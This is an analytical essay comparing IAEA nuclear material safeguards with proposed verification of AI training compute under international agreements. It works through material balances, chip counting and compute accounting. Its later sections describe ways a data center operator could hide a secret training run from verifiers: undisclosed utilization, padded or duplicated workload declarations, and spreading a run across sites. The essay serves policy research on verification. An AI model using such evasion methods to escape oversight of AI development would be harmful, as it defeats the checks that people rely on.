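# Disanalogies between monitoring nuclear material and monitoring AI compute

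## How nuclear material is monitored and what would be monitored in a data center

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Safeguards aim to confirm that the material a state has declared stays in peaceful use and to find any material the state has hidden. The agency does much of this work without an inspector on site, using seals, cameras and radiation sensors. Several groups of researchers now propose similar monitoring for the data centers that train and run AI systems. Whether this could work depends on how closely a data center resembles a plutonium store in the ways that matter to an inspector.

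### Why safeguards follow the material

A nuclear explosive needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, and obtaining one of them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, at around 3 to 5%. The IAEA classifies uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Raising the percentage requires an enrichment plant, which today usually uses long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium barely occurs in nature, but it forms inside reactor fuel. To obtain it, a state must dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically behind heavy shielding, a process called reprocessing.

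More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where the weapons were designed. Knowledge of weapon design has since spread considerably, but the material is still difficult to make. Inspectors who can account for the material therefore don't have to police what physicists know, which would hardly be possible.

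The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The values are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The last figure is larger because low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. At 4% enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to nearly two tonnes of uranium. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of this goal in a letter that July.

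### One cycle at a declared facility

At a plant that turns enriched uranium into reactor fuel, for example, monitoring starts when the state sends the IAEA the plant's design, which inspectors compare with the actual building. The state then reports what the plant holds and what enters and leaves it.

The IAEA decides how closely to check a state's nuclear material based on what the state could do with it. According to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an IAEA report to its member states, analysts map the routes by which a given state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take, using a model of a secret facility that outside experts helped to define. Routes of two years or less count as near term. The agency makes more frequent and more intensive checks on short routes and on those that involve separated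 plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing.

Then the inspectors take measurements, typically when the operator takes inventory. They count and weigh containers and hold radiation detectors against a sample of them. They also take small amounts of material for chemical analysis at the agency's laboratories near Vienna or elsewhere in a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories. Analysts at headquarters then draw up a material balance, which compares what the plant should hold according to its records with what was measured. The agency routinely does this for every plant that handles loose material, such as powder or liquid, if the plant's stock or throughput exceeds one significant quantity.

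A measurement shows only what a container held when inspectors measured it. After they leave, an operator could open the container and swap the contents. So before leaving, inspectors close containers with seals that show tampering and leave cameras running over storage areas, a practice called containment and surveillance. If the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps when they return, they can rely on the old measurement without repeating it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and much of its equipment exists to preserve it.

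Some material has to move between inspectors' visits, and a seal doesn't work on a container that the operator must open. In these cases the agency uses unattended monitoring, in which instruments stay in the facility and record, authenticate and store or transmit data on their own. For example, according to the IAEA, safeguards at Ukraine's central dry store for spent fuel, on the Chornobyl site, rely on unattended monitoring with remote data transmission. Three Ukrainian nuclear power plants have resumed shipping spent fuel there after a suspension that began in 2022 because of the war.

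Finally, the agency draws a conclusion each year about the state as a whole. Analysts compare the state's declarations with the measurements, seals, footage, dust samples that might contain traces of undeclared work, satellite images and trade data. If the state has also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information, the agency may conclude more broadly that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had additional protocols.

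The cycle can fail at its first step, a state's initial report on all its nuclear material. Thirteen states still operate under an old arrangement for countries with very little nuclear material, which suspends both their duty to submit this report and the IAEA's right to verify on site. Without the report, the IAEA has no baseline for later findings, and it no longer draws any conclusion for these states.

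The agency does all this with a small staff. According to its bulletin, the IAEA had a core group of about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent into the field, for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2024, inspectors carried out over 3,000 verification activities in the field, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported. That is an average of a little over two per location, though the number differs greatly between a quiet research reactor and a reprocessing plant. Between visits, the agency relies on equipment. A count repeated in the literature on AI verification is more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The agency's own figure for seals is similar. Inspectors verified about 27,900 in 2021, though that is the number of checks over the year, not the number of seals in place on a given day.

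The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its digital cameras, radiation instruments, unattended systems and electronic seals, which it calculates as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. This figure measures how rarely the equipment breaks down, but not how well it would work against a state determined to deceive it.

### What there is to monitor in a data center

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. AI chips are commonly compared with the H100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU) that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Operators mount several chips in a server and link many servers through a fast network into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The data center is the building that houses the servers, with its power supply and cooling.

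People in the field use "compute" both for the capacity of the chips and for the amount of calculation they have done. The unit for the second is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> of these per second at the precision common in training. In practice large jobs reach only part of that, say 40%. A thousand H100s would then accumulate 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month:

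10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A chip's workload is the job it is running. In training, chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. In inference, they run the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both, as well as other work such as simulating weather. Training produces the model weights, the final set of internal numbers, which are stored as an ordinary file. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

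Inspectors at a nuclear fuel plant follow a single substance from the loading dock through the process and out again. A data center has no single thing to follow. The chips stay in their racks for years, and a training run does not use them up. The computation is over once the chips have done it. The run produces a file of model weights, which anyone with access can copy. "Monitoring compute" can therefore mean keeping track of chips, checking what they have been doing, or watching where the weights go, and a method that works for one of these may be no use for the others.

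### What an agreement might limit, and where the proposals stand

States might agree to register their chips, report large training runs, cap the computation that goes into any one model, or guard certain model weights.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that is among the most detailed and strictest proposals. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that considers AI far beyond human ability likely to cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The ceiling is low by present standards. By the estimates they cite, two openly released models from 2025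 exceeded it, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of about four and gpt-oss-120B by a factor of about five.

To enforce this, a coalition led by the United States and China would first locate existing chips through intelligence work, mandatory reporting, supply-chain records and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside, the first task would be to determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to do this eventually, but these still need development, so inspectors would have continuous physical access at the start. The IAEA, with a few hundred inspectors for over a thousand sites, could not work that way. The draft also restricts some research into algorithms,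 because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Counting chips would not reveal this research, so enforcing the restrictions would depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

No agreement of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues say themselves that the political will does not yet exist.

The United States and China did move closer on other AI matters during 2026. In May their heads of state agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the introduction to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). In September the two governments agreed to open a new bilateral channel, and Washington proposed that each side notify the other of certain AI incidents that bear on national security, as described in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different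 from America's*. The US Trade Representative said that export controls on advanced AI chips were not part of the proposed talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published the same month, pairs an American and a Chinese perspective, by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority over AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems and important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents. A Reuters report on the proposals, which appeared in The Straits Times as *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, is easy to misread, because the proposals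 are modeled on Cold War crisis management and have nothing to do with safeguards in the IAEA's sense. Reuters mentions no monitoring of data centers among them, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

Work on verification is at the research stage. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, sort the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing.

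### The dispute over the analogy

Much of the writing on AI governance compares AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission, and others study deterrence and arms races, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety rules for reactors.

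The idea of an "IAEA for AI" comes up often in this literature, and most analyses that discuss it stress its limits. Critics point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of a shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. They also doubt that anyone can monitor diffuse, fast-changing software the way inspectors monitor nuclear material.

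Hatz thinks such critiques miss much of the analogy's purpose. In Hatz's view, it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes radical proposals discussable, and helps people anticipate what will fail, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. That seems right as a defense of reading nuclear history. But Hatz's sample is limited evidence of how well the analogy holds, because it excludes works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, and so probably leaves out some people who dismissed it early. The defense is also little help in deciding whether to borrow equipment, since whether a seal used on nuclear material would reveal tampering with a server rack depends on how similar the two uses are.

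Most objections to an "IAEA for AI" concern the institution: who would join, who would enforce its findings, and whether it could keep pace. Which monitoring methods work on compute is a separate, technical question. States could found an agency that had no reliable way to check anything, and two rivals could use seals and sensors on each other's data centers without an agency. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes some way toward the second arrangement, with special provision for the United States and China to verify compliance independently.

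The literature on the technical question is thinner and more divided. Several works in the review describe AI as inherently hard to verify because it is software, opaque and useful for almost anything. Sastry and colleagues (2024) respond that chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in ways they can't control data and algorithms. They concede that, unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation that could reveal them, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart. Baker (2023), who studied the record of nuclear arms control, is more hopeful. As Hatz summarizes the argument, verification for AI might become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided that negotiators concentrate on things they can check, such as chips, and that the technical methods are ready before a treaty needs them.

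## Counting kilograms and counting computation

Nuclear safeguards start with bookkeeping, which inspectors check against measurements. Several researchers have proposed applying this idea to data centers through compute accounting, in which an inspector would compare what the chips could have calculated with what the operator says they calculated. The arithmetic is much the same, but nuclear accounting relies on plutonium not vanishing when someone uses it. Even with that advantage, nuclear accounting is less sensitive than one might expect.

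### The material balance

The IAEA draws up a balance for a defined area of a plant, over the time between two stocktakings. It calls the difference between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The closing inventory is the amount people measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and then measures 597 kg in stock. It should have 600 kg, so its MUF is 3 kg. MUF can also be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained material.

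Whether 3 kg matters depends on how well the plant can measure. Each of the four terms has an error, and the IAEA combines these into a standard deviation for the whole balance, σ. If the errors are independent of one another, their squares add up:

σ² = σ²<sub>opening</sub> + σ²<sub>receipts</sub> + σ²<sub>shipments</sub> + σ²<sub>closing</sub>

A MUF smaller than σ could easily be measurement error. A MUF several times larger than σ needs an explanation.

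The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes item facilities from bulk facilities. In an item facility, such as most reactors and stores for reactor fuel, the material stays inside objects that nobody opens. Inspectors count the objects, check their identity and confirm that they are intact. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other value indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Bulk facilities, which include enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants, process the material as a liquid, gas or powder. Inspectors have to measure the material there, and they expect some MUF even if nobody has taken anything.

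Powder is especially hard to account for because it sticks to equipment. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a draft conference paper by a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a plant at Tokai in Japan that made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator had an instrument for measuring the residue in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. One significant quantity is 8 kg, so the measurements couldn't rule out that someone had taken that much. The operator eventually shut the plant down and cleaned out or replaced the equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF had fallen below 10 kg.

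### How large a loss a balance can reveal

Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year with an error of 1%. Its σ is then 80 kg. The inspector has to choose a level of MUF at which to raise an alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that has lost nothing will still show a MUF above 1.645σ, here 132 kg, in 5% of years. An alarm at that level therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5%. For a real loss to set it off 95% of the time, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that the balance reliably reveals is

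(1.645 + 1.645) × σ = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. To detect 8 kg reliably, a balance would need an error of about 0.03%.

The IAEA used to use this formula. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied it to the large reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho and got 246 kg, as Lyman reports. At the time, the agency had accepted that accountancy alone couldn't detect 8 kg at such a plant, and had set a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could achieve. It dropped that goal from the criteria it issued in 1991. Lyman points out that this can be seen as a move to a stricter standard or as a way of hiding an embarrassing result.

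The 1% error in the example is the IAEA's reference value for plutonium at reprocessing plants. Its other values for closing a balance are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 0.8% for uranium at reprocessing plants. The values rise to 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for separate waste stores. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation. Lyman takes the unchanged 1% as a sign that measurement had hardly improved since 1990. This is weak evidence, because an old reference value doesn't show what a particular plant achieves today.

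The agency has a separate set of target values for single measurements, rather than whole balances, and updates it regularly. It bases these targets on a database of more than 30 years of verification measurements, according to *International Target Values* (2022), published by ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research. The targets separate random errors from systematic ones. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next and partly cancel in a sum of many measurements. Systematic errors don't cancel, because a scale that reads 1% too high, for example, does so every time.

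The difference matters for the most obvious remedy, closing the balance more often. The example plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and with a 1% error on that amount, a weekly balance would reliably reveal a loss of about 5 kg. Miller also found that weekly inventories would catch an abrupt loss of 8 kg at a large plant. But stopping a large plant, cleaning out its equipment and measuring everything takes about a week, so a plant could not operate this way. Operators can instead estimate what is inside the equipment while the process continues, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Weekly balances can still miss someone who takes a little each week, and adding them up helps only to the extent that the errors are random.

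Near-real-time accountancy has also disappointed in practice. The operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant and European safeguards officials described the plant's system as fully operational in 2001. A few years later, a pipe there began to leak, eventually spilling a solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The plant's safeguards staff were the first to notice a problem, but only in March 2005, about eight months after the leak started.

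A state trying to carry off 263 kg from a plant like Rokkasho would also have to get the material past seals, cameras and inspectors. The IAEA uses these partly because accountancy is so imprecise at large bulk plants. Still, this is how the best-developed accounting system in arms control performs after decades of work on a substance that doesn't move unless someone moves it.

### Chips are an item case

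A data center looks more like a fuel store than a reprocessing plant. AI chips are discrete objects that stay in their racks, so inspectors can count them instead of weighing material and estimating how much has stuck to pipes. If the register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,992, the eight missing chips need an explanation other than measurement error.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them into their data centers. They would compare the count with the operator's declaration and install cameras to confirm that the chips aren't moved. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimated that inspections limited to AI development in data centers would cost about the same as nuclear nonproliferation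 inspections or less. His estimate assumes that no one can get around the rules by using ordinary consumer chips.

The known tricks for evading item accounting would also work with chips. The IAEA glossary lists two: replacing missing fuel with dummy assemblies, and borrowing material from another facility while inspectors are present. An operator could fill a rack with broken boards or bring in servers from elsewhere during an inspection. Inspectors would therefore have to identify individual chips and test that some of them work. They would also need a reliable list to compare their count with, which depends on tracing chips from the factory.

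For some agreements this would nearly be enough. If states only capped the computing capacity each may own, a verifier would need their declarations and some assurance that they had no hidden clusters, but wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this point. It is a working paper for the research organization RAND and had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

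Most proposals go further and limit what the chips do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a threshold that a thousand H100s can reach in about a month. Counting those chips would not show whether they had been used that month for a banned training run, for answering users' questions, or not at all.

### Computation leaves no stock to measure

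Plutonium that leaves one container has to be somewhere else, such as another container, the waste, the inside of a pipe, or a place where it shouldn't be. Some of it decays and some undergoes nuclear reactions, but these processes follow known laws, and the IAEA's accounts have separate entries for them. This is why the material balance works, and why inspectors who missed something can go back and look for it.

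The reprocessing plant at Tokai, which opened in 1977, shows how long such a search can go on. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged a cumulative difference of 206 kg between the plutonium that had supposedly arrived in spent fuel and the amount the plant had measured. A few months later, it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to decay into americium and 12 kg to the fuel's discarded metal cladding, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. But there was still material to look for more than 25 years after the first shipments.

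Inspectors could not search for past computation as they can for missing nuclear material, because a chip's operations themselves leave no residue to weigh later. If inspectors could not observe a data center in March, they could count its chips in April and work out how much computation the chips could have done in March, but they could not determine from the count what the chips actually did. The remaining evidence would be logs, saved results and copies of model weights, all of which the operator controls and could delete or forge.

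A state that takes 8 kg of plutonium for a weapon has 8 kg less in its civil stock, and material accounting is designed to detect that shortfall. A banned training run leaves no such shortfall, because the state still has all its chips afterwards and can start another run the same day.

A data center with a known number of chips and a known top speed per chip can do only a certain amount of work in a month, and its operator can't save unused capacity for later. An inspector who could match most of the available capacity to legitimate jobs would therefore know that little was left for anything else.

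### Balancing capacity against declared work

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as a register of chip activity that a data center keeps and a verifier checks, to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Earlier writers used the term for estimating how much compute a cloud customer had consumed. Baker and colleagues use it for comparing an estimate of all the compute used with an estimate of the part that declared workloads account for. Ideally, the two estimates would be equal.

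They also explain why one would account for compute rather than another resource that AI developers need. They rate each resource by how specific it is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Inspectors can leave unrelated activities alone when a resource is more specific to AI, and they can more easily find a bulky one without searching everywhere.

| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
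|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips, mostly in data centers | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Chips are the only resource that rates well on both counts. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they compare chips with the other ingredients of AI, not with plutonium. They are a good reason to start with chips, but they don't show that the resulting account would be accurate.

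The balance itself would work roughly as follows. The verifier first establishes how many chips were active and for how long, for instance from electricity meters on the servers. The operator declares the workloads that ran on them. The verifier then checks a sample of these declarations by re-execution, which means running part of a workload again on trusted hardware to see whether it gives the declared result. It counts the operations in the declared workloads, either by calculating them from the model's design and the amount of data, or with software and hardware counters during re-execution. What is left over is

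unaccounted computation = chips × peak rate × utilization × time − declared operations

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that a job reaches. The equation for computation omits the opening and closing inventories found in the material unaccounted for (MUF) equation, because there is no stock of computation at the start or end of the period. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, but unaccounted computation may never have taken place, because the chips may have been idle or slow.

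Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips with a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. They run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

If the whole balance had an error of 2%, σ would be about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. With the same test as for plutonium, the smallest gap that a verifier would reliably detect is

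3.29 × 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks training runs, estimates that training GPT-4 took about this much computation. OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in 2023, has not published the figure. The gap is also 20 times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, though any ceiling in FLOP becomes outdated as algorithms improve. To use this much computation, an operator would have to set aside about 6,600 of the 100,000 chips for the whole period, or all of them for about six days.

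This example assumes that all the chips are identical and work the whole time, that the verifier knows their average utilization, and that the errors follow a bell curve the operator can't influence. The 2% is illustrative, and the following table gives the result for other values.

| Error of the balance (σ) | Smallest gap reliably detected | Equivalent number of chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
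| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 330 |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,300 |
| 2% | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 6,600 |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 16,500 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 33,000 |

Enforcing a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in this way would require keeping the measurement error to about 0.1%. Even 2% seems optimistic. Baker and colleagues, discussing how temperature affects chips, mention that throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day alone when Meta trained Llama 3.

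### Uncertain utilization

The largest source of error is probably utilization. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how engineers set up the job. Values around 50% are common for training. An outside observer has no simple way to tell how fast a chip is computing, and Baker and colleagues expect that significant error bars may remain even with careful modeling.

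One of the methods they propose avoids measuring the rate of computation. The verifier assumes that the operator ran its declared workloads efficiently, and works out how many chip-hours they should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

In the example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the operator truthfully declares 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training work, and the verifier assumes 40% utilization. The declared work then accounts for all 216 million chip-hours, and the balance closes. But if the operator's engineers have reached 45% without disclosing it, the work took only 192 million chip-hours. The operator could use the other 24 million for a secret run of nearly 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

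The verifier could guard against this by assuming a higher utilization, say 50%. An honest operator running at 40% could then account for only 173 million chip-hours, and would come under suspicion over the remaining 43 million. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best utilization achievable in practice and helping less efficient operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that this would amount to technology transfer. The United States and China would find that hard to agree on, given American export controls on AI chips.

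The verifier also needs to know the chip's peak rate, and can't rely on the manufacturer's figure, since the manufacturer may be from the same country as the operator and might collude with it. The verifier could estimate the rate by comparing the chip with known reference chips, or get a better estimate by opening a few samples and scanning their layers.

I think the comparison with plutonium flatters compute accounting here.

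The errors of a scale don't depend on what the operator wants, and an inspector can test the scale with a reference weight. Utilization depends on the operator's software, and the operator will usually know the utilization better than the verifier does. A bell curve describes a scale's errors reasonably well, but not an uncertainty that one side can exploit on purpose, so the 3.29σ test gives a best case for compute.

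### Repeated, padded and duplicated operations

A second method starts from the operations the hardware performed, which the verifier estimates from power use and other physical measurements. Chips often do the same calculation twice, which complicates this method. During training, recomputing an intermediate result can be faster than fetching it from memory. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP, which include only the unique operations the workload requires, from hardware FLOP, which also include the repeats.

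Suppose the measurements indicate 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> hardware FLOP, and the operator declares a training run of 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> model FLOP. The difference of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> could be ordinary recomputation or a secret training run. If the verifier allows 1.25 hardware operations for each model operation, the declared run explains the measured total, but an operator that trains without recomputation can use the whole allowance for something else. Allowing no recomputation would close that loophole but make honest training substantially less efficient. The problem is smaller for inference, where hardware and model FLOP are normally equal.

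The same measurements can also fit different amounts of work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare the smaller option on each server and secretly run the larger one. The operator would then have done 400 FLOP but declared only 200, and could produce genuine results for everything it declared. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting combinations of declarations that are clearly inefficient, as this one is.

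Then there are false declarations. The IAEA's glossary includes falsified records among the ways to conceal a diversion, such as overstating how much material has left a plant. A data center operator would overstate its declared work, and Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do so:

- The operator declares the same workload, or nearly the same one, more often than it ran. The verifier can look for duplicates and require that they be rare.
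- The operator submits code with computations that have no effect on the result, and skips them when it runs the job. The verifier would have to find this padding in the code, perhaps with the help of an AI model. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three to counter.
- The operator declares inference by a large model but produces the answers more cheaply, for instance because they are easy to predict. The verifier can ask for the model's intermediate values as well as its answers.

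Such tricks shift the balance in one direction. If 5% of the declared work in the 100,000-chip example never took place and the verifier missed this, another 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would go undetected. The smallest gap the verifier could reliably detect would grow from 2.0 to 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. More precise meters wouldn't help, because the error is in the declarations.

### Adding up days and data centers

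Frequent balances are much easier for a data center than for a reprocessing plant, because meters can record chip-hours continuously and nobody has to stop the process and clean out the equipment. With a 2% error each day, a daily balance in the example would reveal a gap of about 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so an operator couldn't use the whole data center for a secret run even for one day. If the daily errors were random and independent, adding up 90 daily balances would also reduce the smallest detectable gap for the whole period from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

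An error in the assumed utilization wouldn't cancel in this way, because it would be much the same every day. An operator could then divert a few percent of capacity each day without setting off the alarm. Computation can't be stored, but developers routinely save a partly trained model and resume training later, so a secret run could progress a little at a time, much as a thief could accumulate plutonium in small amounts.

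Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to spread a large training run over many smaller clusters, so a verifier would have to consider a state's data centers together. For ten centers like the one in the example, each with an independent error of 2%, the smallest gap the verifier could reliably detect would be about 6.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If all ten balances shared the same mistaken assumption about utilization, that gap would be 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly ten times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

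## How much matters and how soon it must be detected

A material balance that closes once a year could reveal a theft of plutonium months after the thief has built a weapon. The IAEA therefore sets both a quantity to detect and a deadline for detecting it. It bases the deadline on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb.

### Deadlines that follow from chemistry

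The agency calls this period the conversion time. Its estimates assume that the state already has the necessary facilities, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to transport the stolen material and assemble the bomb. The remaining work is mostly chemistry and metalworking, plus any reprocessing or enrichment the material requires.

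The table below combines conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary with detection goals from an earlier edition, as quoted in Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide, in fresh mixed-oxide fuel or in scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
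| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The 2022 glossary still ties inspection frequency to such goals, but it defines detection time more flexibly, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon. The agency can set a target for a given state, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a certain period.

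Cochran, writing for a safeguards conference after the discovery of Iran's enrichment program, thinks most of these goals are too long. He accepts the estimate that converting metal takes 7 to 10 days, and calculates from shipping dates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Under a one-month goal, a state could finish its parts almost three weeks before the detection deadline. He would set each goal at the lower end of the conversion time, but doubts that even this would leave enough time for diplomacy.

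Diplomacy can take much longer than 7 to 10 days, as it did with Iran. The agency has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council 15 months later, in September 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). This case doesn't show how fast the board would act on clear evidence of a theft.

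The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium is probably the most outdated, because of the centrifuge. By Cochran's figures, making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If a state starts from reactor fuel enriched to 4% and wastes much of the uranium-235, it needs only about 900. A hidden plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would need 13 months for the first route and about 65 days for the second. Cochran quotes an estimate by Marvin Miller that such a plant could fit into roughly 500 square meters and draw less than 100 kilowatts. A declared centrifuge plant can also switch to weapon-grade material quickly, since centrifuges reach full production within hours of a change, while the older gaseous diffusion plants took months.

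### Short-notice inspections

The agency deals with fast enrichment partly by making inspections unpredictable. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice. They look for changed pipework, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for uranium particles, which could reveal enrichment above the declared level. Six countries with an interest in centrifuges developed the basic approach in the early 1980s, and particle sampling made it much more effective from 1995. But according to Miller, inspectors still couldn't tell if a plant produced more low-enriched uranium than it declared, and the operator could feed the surplus to a hidden plant elsewhere.

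Fuel fabrication plants have a different arrangement, which looks useful for data centers. The operator regularly submits operating data to a secure electronic mailbox, for example once a day. Inspectors then arrive on a random date with little warning and compare the plant with the latest entries, so the operator has to submit its data before knowing which day they will check.

A data center could submit signed daily declarations of its workloads in the same way, and inspectors could pick some of the workloads to re-run. A surprise visit alone would achieve less than at an enrichment plant, because an operator can stop a computing job in the time it takes inspectors to get through the front gate, while uranium particles remain on surfaces even after the operator has restored the pipes.

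### A deadline for a training run

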